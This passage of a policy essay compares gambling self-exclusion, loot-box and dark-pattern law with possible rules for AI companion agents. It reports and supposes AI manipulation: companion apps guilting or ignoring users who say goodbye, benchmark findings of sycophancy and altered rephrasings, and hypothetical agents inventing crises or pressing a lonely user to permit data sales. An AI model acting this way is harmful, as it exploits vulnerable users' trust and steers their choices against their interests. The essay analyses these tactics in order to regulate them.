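Of the same repeat payers, 91% also used licensed operators, so most had added illegal sites to their usual gambling instead of switching. Some probably wanted to avoid the controls on licensed sites. SBC News (2025) lists no stake limits, weak identity or financial checks, and better odds among the attractions of illegal sites. *Gambling Commission* (2026), another Gambling.com article, reports that wariness of data checks and searches for sites outside GAMSTOP are two of the main things that lead people to illegal sites.

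Self-exclusion can still be worthwhile with leakage on this scale. Even if all of the 8% had moved because of GAMSTOP, they would have to lose many times more than before to cancel out the benefit to the 75% who stopped gambling online, and nobody has measured whether they do.

Controls on AI agents could drive more users to unregulated alternatives than gambling controls do. An illegal casino has to take deposits and pay out winnings, so banks can try to block the payments, and regulators can at least estimate how many people visit the site. Someone who runs a free language model at home makes no payments to block and no site visits to count. If the law made mainstream agents less warm and more critical, the loneliest users would have the most reason to look for a warmer one.

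Most people probably wouldn't go to the trouble of installing their own model to avoid the controls. Ruth likes an agent that knows her and can order her groceries, and a model she installed herself couldn't do either at first. The risk that she would switch also depends on the rule. She would have little reason to leave over a spending limit, but a ban on sympathetic conversation would remove what she came for.

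### Watching for signs of dependence

British operators must also look for customers who may be coming to harm, and contact them. *Financial risk assessments update* (Rhodes, 2026) lists spending patterns, time spent gambling and changes in payment methods among the signs they must monitor.

Since August 2024, gambling operators have had to check public records for signs of serious money trouble, such as bankruptcy, when a customer's deposits minus withdrawals reach a threshold. These records don't show ordinary arrears. The threshold was £500 over 30 days at first and is now £150 (Webster and Sutcliffe, 2026, *Financial vulnerability checks*). In the first three months, operators checked an average of 7% of active accounts, and 78% of the results arrived within ten minutes.

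In July 2026, the Commission therefore decided to add assessments based on credit files. They will start with people who deposit over £5,000 in 24 hours, according to the Gambling Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026). The thresholds will eventually fall to £1,000 in a day or £3,000 in 90 days, with lower ones for customers under 25. Fewer than 3% of accounts should need an assessment.

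Gambling operators contacted customers 5.2 million times between January and March 2026, 32% more than a year earlier. Most of these contacts were automated, and direct contacts fell by 9%. The figures don't show whether the contacts led anyone to gamble less.

Gibson's case also shows how much a firm can miss. Betfair repeatedly asked where his money came from, and he showed it evidence of a large property portfolio. His account manager found him calm, level-headed and rational. Gibson had hidden his gambling problem, and the trial judge thought Betfair could hardly have found it from betting data alone.

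A provider of AI agents would often know much more. Ruth has told her agent about the quarrel, the empty evenings and possibly the overdraft. The provider could use software to search such conversations for signs of dependence, as Sharma's team did, without a person reading them.

Even a fairly accurate detector of dependence would mostly flag the wrong people. Suppose 2% of users are dependent, and the detector flags 80% of them but also 5% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, it would correctly flag 16 and wrongly flag 49. If the provider sent each of them a message expressing concern, about three quarters of the recipients would not need it, and some would find it insulting or frightening. On this evidence, the provider could reasonably ask flagged users a gentle question, but not cut them off.

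All 1,000 users lose privacy. Conversations can reveal a user's health, marriage and opinion of their boss, whereas gambling records show when someone played and what it cost. Users who know that software is looking for signs of distress may stop mentioning distress, even when talking about it would have helped. If wariness of financial checks already leads some gamblers to illegal sites, closer inspection of private conversations could similarly drive away the people it is supposed to protect.

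A list of dependent users would also be valuable to an AI provider's sales department. The Commission will forbid gambling operators from using credit assessments for commercial purposes. AI providers would need the same restriction on their lists of dependent users, but it would be harder to enforce because they might not need a list to target these users. The models in Williams and Carroll's experiment learned to identify vulnerable users by themselves.

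The British rules usefully require stronger grounds for checking more sensitive information. Operators may look at public records when a customer's spending is fairly low, but her spending must be much higher before they may see her credit file. An AI provider could likewise begin with hours, late-night use and purchases, and analyse what Ruth writes only if she agrees, showing the result only to her. This would miss some people who need help. But compulsory analysis of everyone's conversations would intrude on their privacy, and nobody has yet shown that contacting dependent users does them good.

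### Making the industry pay

Since April 2025, licensed gambling firms have paid a statutory levy that funds research, prevention and treatment. Clifford Chance (2025) says the levy is meant to make contributions consistent across the industry. Irwin Mitchell's *Gambling regulations Overhaul* explains that each firm pays a percentage of what it takes from customers, minus prizes and winnings. Online casinos pay 1.1%, or £1.10 for every £100 their customers lose.

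A government could collect a levy from AI providers without reading conversations, deciding whether Ruth's preferences are her own, or identifying the 300 people out of 1,000 whom a provider's mistake had harmed. The money could pay for the research that is most obviously missing, including independent trials that last a year or more and studies of agents that buy things and send messages.

A levy on revenue would fit AI companies less well than casinos. A casino's revenue consists of its customers' losses, so a firm whose customers lose more pays more. An AI company's revenue comes from programmers and accountants as well as lonely people, and a free companion app with a million devoted users may have hardly any revenue. A levy on hours of personal conversation would fit the harm better and give providers a reason not to prolong conversations, but someone would first have to decide which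 hours were personal. A small levy on revenue would be crude but easy to collect. It could pay for the research needed to design a better one, though it would not change Ruth's agent in the meantime.

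## What do the loot-box rules teach about defining a harmful feature?

A gambling regulator can license only what the law defines as gambling, and for about a decade that definition has been hard to apply to video games. A player buys a loot box without knowing what is in it. She might get a rare character, but far more often she gets something she didn't want. The football game *EA Sports FC* sells packs of player cards this way. In many mobile games, players pay to draw characters at random, a system known as gacha.

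### What a 1% chance costs

Suppose a box costs €3 and has a 1% chance of containing the character a player wants. On average she will need 1/0.01, or 100, boxes, so the character costs her €300. Many players will pay much less or much more than that, because:

- Chance of still not having the character after *n* boxes = 0.99^*n*

Half of the players who keep buying get the character within 69 boxes, for €207 or less. But 37% don't have it after 100 boxes, and about 5% don't have it after 298, which cost €894. If the company sold the character for €300, it would earn the same from these players on average, and none of them would pay more than €300.

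Some games guarantee the character after a fixed number of failures. If the ninetieth box always contains it, the average cost falls to about €179 and nobody pays more than €270. But a player who has opened 80 boxes without success knows she can get the character for at most €30 more, so the guarantee also makes it harder to stop.

Many games also price their boxes in gems or coins, which players buy in bundles, so the player sees a price of 160 gems and not €3. Consumer authorities across the EU have objected to this bundling and to unclear real prices, according to Servant Volquin (2026), in *Video games. Will the European Commission ban virtual currencies?*

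### A prize that isn't money

Gambling laws, including Britain's Gambling Act, usually define gambling as having a stake, an element of chance and a prize of money or money's worth. A character that the player can't sell doesn't count as money's worth, so a loot box containing it generally falls outside the Act, however much the player spends. It is less clear whether the Act applies if players can sell their winnings for cash on other websites.

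The test works well for roulette, which few people would play for long without a cash prize, but it makes little sense as a measure of harm. The unlucky player is €894 poorer whether or not she can resell the character, and a roulette player at least has a chance of getting some money back.

Belgian law is broader, because a prize of any kind can be enough. In 2018 the Belgian Gaming Commission announced that paid loot boxes were illegal games of chance and that companies selling them risked prosecution. The Dutch regulator focused on boxes whose contents players could trade, and imposed penalties of up to €10 million on EA over the card packs in its FIFA games. In March 2022 the highest Dutch administrative court annulled the penalties. It held that the packs were not a separate game, because most players obtained and opened them as part of a larger football game that depended on skill.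 The same pack could therefore be illegal gambling in Belgium but not in the Netherlands.

If a regulator objected to the agent's habit of taking Ruth's side, its provider could borrow the Dutch argument and reply that the habit is one small part of a service that also orders groceries and answers questions about boilers. Legislators would have to specify whether a statute applies to the service, the conversation or the single reply.

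### What happened in Belgium

Large companies such as Nintendo, EA, Valve and Psyonix obeyed the Belgian announcement and stopped selling loot boxes there, according to MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study*. Many others kept selling them. *The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work* (Xiao, 2023) reports that 82 of the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in Belgium in mid-2022 still sold loot boxes for real money. Among games designed for minors, the share was between 54.2% and 80.2%.

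Belgium's justice minister accepted the findings. The Gaming Commission had too little money to enforce the rule properly, and players could get round it. Xiao opened British loot boxes while in Belgium, and Petrovskaya and Xiao cite other research showing that Belgian players do the same.

The share of all companies that broke the law could be lower than 82%, because that figure describes the bestsellers left after the ban. One reviewer of the study noted that when companies obey the ban by withdrawing their games, the remaining games move up the rankings even if they gain no players. Karhulahti (2022), who oversaw the peer review, published the reviewers' objections in *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their "ban"*.

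Karhulahti also questioned what the study had counted. In *Wild Rift*, players couldn't directly buy the energy that opened the boxes. As Karhulahti understood it, they could buy a season pass, play more, earn different rewards, get energy from those and then open a box. It is hard to say whether that counts as selling loot boxes. A strict definition would let companies avoid the rules by adding steps between payment and prize, while a loose one would cover almost any game with both purchases and luck.

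Low compliance after four years does not prove that a ban is useless. Karhulahti compares the ban with Finland's bicycle helmet law. Officials said they would not fine anyone for breaking that law, yet helmet use rose from 35% to 60% over about two decades. The law may not have caused the increase, and the comparison seems weaker for loot boxes because cyclists have their own reasons to wear helmets, while games companies lose money by complying.

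A Belgian player who had spent heavily on *Top War: Battle Game* later sued Apple, which had offered the game in its App Store, for €67,813. Vixio's *Belgium Loot-Box Ruling Could Be Bad News For Digital Platforms* (2025) reports that an Antwerp court confirmed in January 2025 that paid loot boxes were illegal and asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance on open questions. The parties then settled, according to *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*, so the Court of Justice never answered.

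### Publishing the odds

China has required games to publish the odds of their loot boxes since 2017. In *Gaming the System*, Xiao, Henderson and colleagues (2021) checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there. Of the 91 with loot boxes, 95.6% published odds somewhere, but only 5.5% showed them automatically on the page where players bought the box. In a similar British sample, where only Apple's rules required disclosure, 64% of games with loot boxes published odds.

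Britain decided in 2022 not to extend its gambling law to loot boxes and asked the industry to regulate itself. The industry's rules took effect on 18 July 2024. Researchers examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in the six months before that date and again in the six months after. Only 23.5% of the games with loot boxes disclosed that they had them, and none sought the explicit parental consent that the rules required before enabling under-18s to buy them.

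Even disclosing accurate odds may not change spending much. In a survey of Chinese players by Xiao and colleagues, most loot-box buyers had seen the odds, but only about a fifth of that group said they had spent less as a result. Someone who reads "1%" may still not realise that she has a 37% chance of spending €300 without getting the item. A more useful notice might give the amount a buyer would need to spend for a 95% chance of getting it.

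The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, did not try to settle whether loot boxes are gambling. In January 2025 it accused the company behind the game *Genshin Impact* of misleading players about the odds and the real cost of rare prizes. The company agreed to pay $20 million, disclose its odds and exchange rates, and stop selling loot boxes to under-16s without a parent's consent. The settlement binds only that company. A deception claim would also fail against a company that had told its users the truth, as Ruth's provider has.

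### Does opening boxes lead to gambling?

Legislators often justify these rules by pointing to problem gambling. Zendle and Cairns (2018) surveyed 7,422 gamers and found that those with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. Many studies have since found the same. Garea, Drummond and colleagues (2021) combined 15 of them and found a modest correlation of 0.26, which means that differences in gambling problems account for about 7% of the variation in loot-box spending. Xiao and colleagues found a weaker correlation in China.

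A correlation between buying loot boxes and gambling doesn't show what causes it. Loot boxes might teach young people to enjoy gambling, people who already gamble too much might enjoy loot boxes, or impulsive people might do more of both. Brooks and Clark followed young adults for six months and found that non-gamblers who bought loot boxes were more likely to take up gambling. This supports the first explanation, but they couldn't randomly assign people to buy loot boxes, so impulsiveness might still explain the result.

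The case for regulating loot boxes doesn't depend entirely on whether they help to cause gambling. If people with gambling problems are drawn to loot boxes, they can lose money on them even after registering with GAMSTOP, which covers only licensed gambling. But causation does affect which rule would help. Keeping minors away from loot boxes would prevent later gambling only if loot boxes help to cause it, whereas a spending limit could protect existing gamblers in either case.

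### Age ratings and bans for minors

Since September 2024, Australia has given new games with paid loot boxes at least an M rating, which means they aren't recommended for children under 15. The rating is only advice, so a shop may still sell the game to a ten-year-old. PEGI, the European rating system, went slightly further in June 2026. It now rates games with paid random items 16 by default and also considers daily rewards and time-limited offers, according to Osborne Clarke's *Games and interactive entertainment*.

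Brazil has banned loot boxes in games that are aimed at minors or that minors are likely to play. The law was signed in September 2025 and took effect in March 2026. Given what happened in Belgium, someone should count the loot boxes in Brazil's bestselling games before other countries copy the law.

Article 15 of the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act covers "paid-for variable reward systems", which include prize wheels and card packs as well as loot boxes, according to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026). Adults could still buy them, but games would have to show the types of item on offer and the odds of each, and let every player turn the whole system off. The draft also requires spending limits, according to *EU Digital Fairness Act would tighten rules on loot boxes* (Evans, 2026). The Act would ban paid loot boxes for minors, along with purchases that help them win or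 progress.

Article 14 of the draft would require games that sell currencies such as gems or coins to show what each item costs in real money, ignoring bulk bonuses. As Petrov explains the rule, if a player pays €100 for 10,000 coins and gets 2,000 more as a bonus, the game would have to price a 1,000-coin item at €10, not €8.33. Minors could use paid currencies only with a parent's approval. Petrov notes that the draft leaves unclear whether a child without that approval could still spend coins she already has.

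The rules for minors apply if a company is reasonably certain that a player is under 18, or if the game is aimed at minors. Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026) describes a version that leaked the day before the official proposal. In that version, a game could be treated as aimed at minors based on evidence such as an age rating suitable for under-18s or an audience that was at least a quarter minors.

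This is circular. Petrov points out that a game that sells loot boxes now gets a rating of 16, and that rating could be used to show that the game is aimed at minors and so can't sell them. In practice, a publisher would need an 18 rating to keep its loot boxes. The Scottish Games Network's *The EU Digital Fairness Act* (2026) objects that a rating indicates which ages a game is suitable for, not the audience its makers have in mind. The objection is fair, and it applies well beyond games. A legislator who borrows an existing label avoids writing a definition, but the label was made for another purpose and may not suit the new law.

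Two European trade bodies called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate" in a statement quoted in Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026). They argue that age ratings, parental controls and spending tools already protect players. The German industry association complains that the draft treats a 17-year-old like a six-year-old. The British results don't support the industry's case for self-regulation, but they also don't show that the German complaint is wrong.

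BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, welcomed the Commission's proposal but wanted stricter rules. Its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) asked for a ban on paid loot boxes and paid virtual currencies, without limiting either to minors. The European Parliament may be receptive to restrictions, since it voted 483 to 92 in November 2025 for a resolution asking the Commission to address loot boxes and in-game currencies in the Act, according to *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*.

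### Streaks, gifts and agreement

A companion app could contain an actual loot box, such as a €3 mystery gift that unlocks a random outfit, photograph or confession from Ruth's favourite character. A rule like Article 15 could cover this without relying on a theory of emotional dependence. An inspector could find the gift by opening the app's shop. The provider could sell the outfits at fixed prices instead, and Ruth would lose little except the suspense.

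Several other features are equally easy to distinguish from the rest of a product. *What is the Digital Fairness Act?* lists badges, penalties for staying away and notifications among addictive designs. A companion app could use all of them, for example by showing a flame that goes out if Ruth misses an evening. The provider could remove the flame overnight without deleting what her agent has stored about which bread she likes.

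But an agent can reproduce a deleted feature in words. Without showing a flame on the screen, it could tell Ruth that they have talked for forty evenings in a row and that it would hate to break the run. A games company that loses its loot boxes has to design and ship a replacement, which an inspector can see, while an agent could improvise one in a sentence to one user. Sibony and colleagues note that the draft Act also bans conduct that undermines compliance with its digital rules. A regulator could try to use that clause against the agent's remark, but it would first have to find out about the remark.

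Warmth and agreement are harder still, because the right amount of them isn't zero. A government can ban loot boxes for children without working out how many a child should open, but it can't ban agreement, because sometimes Ruth is right about her sister. To decide whether the agent agreed with her too readily, someone has to know what happened in the quarrel, or at least what a sensible friend would have said. Unlike a loot box, an agent's agreeableness also has no price, no moment of purchase and no odds written down in software.

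Drafters could also define a random reward so broadly that the definition includes ordinary AI tools. Language models and image generators usually choose partly at random among possible outputs. Suppose a user pays €0.10 for each attempt at a picture, and one attempt in five is good enough. She will spend €0.50 on average for an acceptable picture, and what she gets each time depends on chance. A literal reading of a ban on paid random rewards might cover this, though presumably nobody wants it to.

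One way to exclude the picture is to ask whether the seller created the uncertainty. A games company already has the character and could sell it for a fixed price, but chooses to make the player draw for it, whereas the image provider isn't withholding a perfect picture. This test would cover the mystery gift. It would also cover an agent that deliberately varied its affection to keep Ruth guessing, although proving that would require the provider's internal documents or experiments. It wouldn't cover an agent that was reliably affectionate, which is what Ruth likes about hers.

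A law could require every provider to publish a figure similar to loot-box odds, showing how often its model sides with people who are in the wrong. The figure could come from a test like the one Cheng and colleagues ran on Reddit posts, and it would help regulators and journalists compare products. But providers might train their models to pass the test, and a result from a model with no conversation history might not hold for an agent with a year of Ruth's conversations. If the Chinese survey is any guide, most users would see the figure and keep using the product as before.

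Belgium had an easier task than regulating AI agents. One researcher with an iPhone could find the loot boxes in the country's bestselling games, but the regulator still couldn't make companies remove them. The lawsuit against Apple suggests a cheaper way to enforce such rules, by making app stores responsible for the features they can check. A store could refuse any companion app that sells mystery gifts or punishes missed days. But its reviewers would have no practical way to find out whether an agent had spent a year taking a woman's side against her sister.

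## Do dark-pattern bans reach a system that persuades in conversation?

Dark-pattern bans apply to an interface because of its effect on people's choices, whether or not it contains a particular object such as a loot box. In principle, they could therefore cover a sentence that an agent has just generated. But legislators wrote them to stop companies from steering people away from what they want, and Ruth's agent gives her what she wants.

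### How the tricks work

The British designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010. Some patterns hide things, such as a fee that appears only on the last page or a box for insurance that the shop has already ticked. Others pressure the user with a false countdown or a refusal button that reads "No, I prefer to pay full price". Obstruction makes one choice slow, for example by letting customers join with a click but making them telephone to leave. Nagging repeats a request until the user gives in.

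Estimates of how common dark patterns are depend heavily on the definition. Mathur and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, used software to search about 11,000 shopping websites and found dark patterns on 11% of them. Kitson (2026), in *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*, reports that the European Commission found manipulative tactics on more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps, and estimates that these cost EU consumers €10.3 billion a year.

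The best-known experiment is in Luguri and Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They told nearly 2,000 American adults that a company had signed them up for identity-theft protection, free at first and then for a monthly fee. One group saw a plain choice between accepting and declining, and 11.3% accepted. A second group saw mild dark patterns. For example, the screen recommended accepting, and people who wanted to decline had to click through to a statement that they did not want to protect their data. Of this group, 25.8% accepted. A third group also had to sit through warnings about identity theft and answer a confusingly worded final question, and 41.9% accepted.

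Without dark patterns, 11.3% of people accepted the plan. So at least 56% of those who accepted under the mild patterns, and 73% of those who accepted under the aggressive ones, would have declined without them. The aggressive patterns made people angry but the mild ones did not, so a company could use mild patterns to more than double its sales without annoying its customers. Under dark patterns, a much higher price made no detectable difference to how many people accepted.

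In a second experiment, hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best, while messages urging people to act now did not increase sales. Even so, false urgency is one of politicians' favourite examples of a dark pattern, perhaps because it is easy to recognise.

These results are persuasive because the plain screen shows what people chose when nobody interfered. A conversation has no obvious plain version, so someone has to decide how warm a neutral agent would be before anyone can measure how much a warmer one has changed Ruth's choices.

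### What the existing laws forbid

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Commission fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025, partly under this article. X had let anyone buy the blue tick without properly checking who they were, although users could take it as proof of identity.

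Article 25 has two large gaps. It does not apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers, which excludes much of what a shop does to its customers. It also binds only online platforms, meaning services that store what users post and spread it to the public. Ruth's conversations are private, so they fall outside it. ChatGPT's designation as a search engine doesn't change this, because Article 25 does not apply to search engines.

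The directive does reach Ruth's provider, because it covers every trader. The Commission describes it as a "general safety net" in its explanatory memorandum to the Digital Fairness Act. It forbids misleading or aggressive conduct that is likely to make an average consumer take a decision she would not otherwise have taken. Authorities have to prove a breach case by case, unless the conduct is on the directive's list of practices that are always unfair.

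Under California's privacy law, an agreement that a company obtains through dark patterns does not count as consent. The definition covers any interface that substantially subverts or impairs a user's autonomy, even if nobody intended that effect. An agent might tell Ruth, on a bad evening, that it could comfort her better if she let the company sell her data to its partners. If a regulator classed this as a dark pattern, the company would not have her consent to the sale, and nobody would need to prove that she had suffered any harm. But the rule applies only to her data, so it would not address how she spends her evenings with the agent.

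The FTC relies mainly on its general powers over deceptive and unfair practices, along with a 2010 law on online subscriptions. In 2022 Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million over a confusing button layout. Players could buy an item by accident while trying to wake the game from sleep mode or preview the item. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC had accused it of enrolling people in Prime without their consent and making it hard to cancel. Amazon staff had called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War.

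These customers had not wanted the purchase or the subscription, so the FTC could point to a charge they never agreed to. Ruth's case would probably not meet the FTC's test for unfairness. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Ruth can avoid the injury by cancelling, and she would say that she benefits.

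### Article 10 and its blacklist

Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would apply to every trader with an online interface. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it would ban interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It would close both gaps in Article 25 by covering traders that aren't platforms and commercial practices that Article 25 leaves to consumer law.

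A new part of the Act's annex lists ten practices that would be unlawful in all circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal says they include fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and needlessly complicated ways of refusing. Stanciuc adds false claims of low stock and pre-ticked extras. An authority that found one of these practices would not need to show how it affected anyone. The Commission could add to the list by itself through a delegated act. Under the 2005 directive, only the legislature can add banned practices, and opponents may argue that a new outright ban is too important to leave to the Commission. Sibony and colleagues would go further and let the Commission update the whole blacklist, including the parts that apply offline.

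Precise rules leave loopholes, though. The law professor Christoph Busch points out one in the draft's section on subscriptions (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues 2026, in *Digitalregeln*). A company would need the customer's express confirmation before turning a free trial into a paid contract, but a companion app could avoid this requirement by charging one euro for the trial.

The Commission's maximum fine for large infringements across the EU is 6% of worldwide turnover. When national authorities act together in a cross-border case, the maximum need only be 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. A company that earns €10 billion worldwide, including €1 billion in those countries, would risk a fine of €600 million from the Commission but perhaps only €40 million from the national authorities.

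The draft Digital Fairness Act is also circular about which law takes priority. It turns every reference to the old directive into a reference to the new Act, so Article 25 of the Digital Services Act would give way to the Digital Fairness Act. But the Digital Fairness Act gives way to the Digital Services Act where they overlap. A court would presumably resolve the conflict, though legislators could prevent it by adding one sentence.

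It is less clear whether an agent's words are part of its "interface". In an ordinary online shop, the interface is the page and its buttons, and the product is separate. But Ruth does everything by talking to her agent, including ordering, complaining and cancelling, so there is a good argument that the conversation is the interface. Her provider would reply that the conversation is the product. DSA Observatory (2026) describes an academic proposal that would settle this by extending consumer law to all influences, designs and interactions that people meet online. Even without that change, the draft keeps the ban on misleading and aggressive conduct, which doesn't depend on the word "interface".

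### Is the problem only enforcement?

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, argued a year before the proposal that no new law was necessary. In *Digital fairness*, it points out that the 2005 directive already prohibits false scarcity and obstacles to cancellation, and that data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act cover much of the rest. In its view, enforcement is lacking. It wants authorities to have more money, more staff and better monitoring tools, and to investigate interface design jointly. It fears that new legal concepts would create vague standards that burden companies already obeying the law.

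The association is largely right about the classic tricks, and even Domínguez de Olazábal, who disagrees with it about nearly everything else, concedes that consumer law often prohibits them already. But the law did not stop them spreading, and the Commission's figure of 80% suggests that companies do not much fear a rule that requires an elaborate assessment each time. A blacklist partly answers the industry's own complaint, because it makes enforcement cheaper. It may also make the law less vague. The law firm Goodwin (2025) observes that existing laws describe dark patterns in different terms, such as "coerce", "subvert" and "materially distort", so a company can face parallel proceedings under different definitions.

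The association's argument is weaker for AI agents. The association says the AI Act already makes manipulative techniques unlawful, but it doesn't mention how much an authority would have to prove besides the use of those techniques.

### Defeating a wish and fulfilling one

A dark pattern gets users to accept something they don't want, which makes it different from a consensual harm, where users get what they want. In the third group of Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, most of the people who accepted the plan didn't want it. But Ruth wants an agent that takes her side, and she would keep her current one even if the provider also offered her a plain version.

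The Commission has made much the same distinction. It would ban dark patterns for everyone, but leave features that encourage compulsive use on for adults unless they switch them off. When reporters asked why, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said many adults like these features, such as streaks in apps for exercise and language learning, according to *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

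The table applies the distinction to several things an agent might do.

| What the agent does | Does it defeat the user's wish? | Would a ban on dark patterns reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a warranty to Ruth's order unless she objects | Yes | Yes, as a pre-ticked box in words |
| Falsely tells her the last coat is about to sell out | Yes | Yes |
| Asks her again and again to reconsider cancelling | Yes | Yes |
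| Pleads with Dana to stay when she says goodnight | Usually | Probably |
| Tells Ruth that her sister was in the wrong | No | Probably not |
| Is good company every evening | No | No |

An agent that buys things can reproduce nearly every trick of a dishonest shop, but existing law covers most of them, whether they appear on a button or in a sentence. The remaining gap is the agreement and companionship that Ruth pays for. EDRi (2025) wants to treat more of this as exploitation, and argues that harmful designs do not always deceive people but may capture their attention and make it harder to disengage. That describes Dana, but not obviously Ruth, who doesn't want to disengage.

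The distinction also depends on which preference counts. When Dana says goodnight she wants to leave, but ten seconds later, after an intriguing question, she wants to stay. The provider's lawyer would say that the agent fulfilled her second wish, while Dana's lawyer would say that it created that wish to override the first. Asking her the next morning which preference should count might settle the dispute, but no dark-pattern law yet requires that.

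### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and his co-authors tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model pose as a user, chat for a while and then say goodbye, 1,200 times in all. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of farewells drew an attempt to keep the user from leaving, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz.

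The researchers sorted these replies into six tactics. The app might suggest that the user was leaving too soon, or hint at something she would miss, such as a photograph it had just taken. It might act hurt and say that it needed her, or press her to answer questions. Sometimes it ignored her goodbye, or the character grabbed her arm in the story and told her she couldn't go.

The researchers then tested these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. After saying goodbye, some participants sent up to 14 times as many messages as people whose chatbot simply let them go. That is still only a few messages, because the comparison group sent hardly any after their goodbye. Participants stayed because they were curious, or because they were annoyed and answered back, not because they were enjoying themselves.

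That makes the farewell tactics look more like dark patterns than consensual harms. The user has said she wants to leave, the app tries to keep her, and she stays without enjoying it more. The draft Digital Fairness Act would also remove a technical obstacle by counting continued use of a service as a transactional decision. An authority could argue that pleading with users to stay is undue pressure, or a repeated attempt to reverse their decision, which the blacklist forbids.

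The hint about a photograph is harder to challenge. It contains no threat and perhaps no lie, and friends often say "oh, before you go" to each other. Curiosity was also more effective at keeping people in the chat, while needy and coercive messages did most to make people feel manipulated and want to give up the app. In the identity-theft experiment, mild patterns likewise provoked no backlash. A company that studied its own figures would therefore drop the needy messages and keep the hints, which would make its product better at keeping people and harder to prosecute.

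### Scoring chatbots for dark patterns

*DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test for dark patterns in general-purpose language models. Its 660 prompts cover six categories: favouring the developer's own products, "sneaking" (changing the meaning of a text that the user only asked the model to rephrase), producing harmful content, sycophancy, claiming to be human-like, and trying to build a friendship that keeps the user coming back. The researchers ran the prompts on 14 models from five companies and used other language models to judge the answers. They found a dark pattern in 48% of cases on average, with individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. Sneaking appeared in 79% of the relevant tests and sycophancy in 13%.

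The 48% figure comes from testing models that companies have since replaced, with prompts that the researchers wrote to provoke the behaviour, so it isn't the rate in ordinary use. The categories also stretch the term "dark pattern". If a lonely man asks a chatbot to be his friend and it warmly agrees, *DarkBench* may count this as a tactic to retain him, even though the chatbot did what he asked. A regulator who adopted the whole test as a legal standard would ban some consensual harms as dark patterns. That might be good policy, but it would need the kind of justification that Feinberg and Conly argue about.

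Later tests concentrate on companionship and well-being. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts based on how people describe their attachments to chatbots, and checks whether a model encourages the attachment or keeps some distance. All the models tested encouraged attachment more often than they kept their distance. *HumaneBench*, also from 2025, varied the instructions given to models before the conversation. Most of the 15 models behaved harmfully when told to disregard users' well-being. Companies write such instructions for their own products and rarely publish them, so a model's good score is weak evidence of how an app that another company has built on it will behave.

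### The AI Act's ban, element by element

Article 5 of the AI Act looks better suited to agents, because it was written for AI and is not limited to interfaces. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To apply point (a) to Ruth's provider, an authority would have to establish three things.

The system must use a subliminal technique, or one that is purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Ruth reads every word, so nothing is subliminal. An agent that invents a crisis to keep her talking is deceptive. An agent that says it missed her is also saying something false, unless it has feelings, but she knows it is software and may take the remark as a pleasantry. Purpose is harder to establish. If the provider instructed the agent to make lonely users feel guilty, the instruction proves the purpose. If the agent became warm because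 users rated warm answers more highly, perhaps nobody intended anything beyond pleasing customers. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, which eases that problem, but someone must still show that Ruth's agent uses such a technique and isn't merely pleasant.

The technique must also materially distort her behaviour, meaning that it appreciably impairs her ability to make an informed decision and so leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have taken. This is easier to picture with a single purchase than with a gradual change. Ruth came to see less of her sister through several hundred small decisions to stay in, each sensible enough, and we cannot observe what she would have decided without the technique.

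Finally, the distortion must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The provider need not have intended the harm, and it may accumulate over time, according to the Act's recitals (the explanations that precede its articles), which fits Ruth's case. Psychological harm can count. An agent that talked a user into violence or self-harm would clearly qualify. The trials so far have found roughly a slight drop in users' contact with other people, or in their satisfaction with them, which might well be too small to qualify.

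Point (b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they distort her behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It does not require a manipulative technique. It could protect a user with severe depression whose AI companion discourages her from seeing a doctor. It is less likely to protect Ruth, a solvent adult with too few friends, because the recitals' examples of a social or economic situation are extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority, which are very different from hers.

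Warmth that seems sincere could therefore fall outside the ban at every step, because it involves no material lie, no particular hidden aim and no decision that the user disowns. In the doctoral thesis *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, which uses AI companions as a case study, Boine (2025) calls the ban under-inclusive and attributes this to mistaken assumptions in EU law about human rationality and free will. Drafters who assume that adults are rational and can be misled only by tricks will write a law against tricks. The criticism has force, but a ban that did not require a trick would need some other way to distinguish Ruth's agent from a good friend, a novelist or a charming hairdresser.

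### Inspecting words that nobody has written yet

An inspector can document a pre-ticked box with a photograph, but an agent may never word a farewell the same way twice. An authority therefore has to investigate how often the agent uses a persuasive tactic, and on which users.

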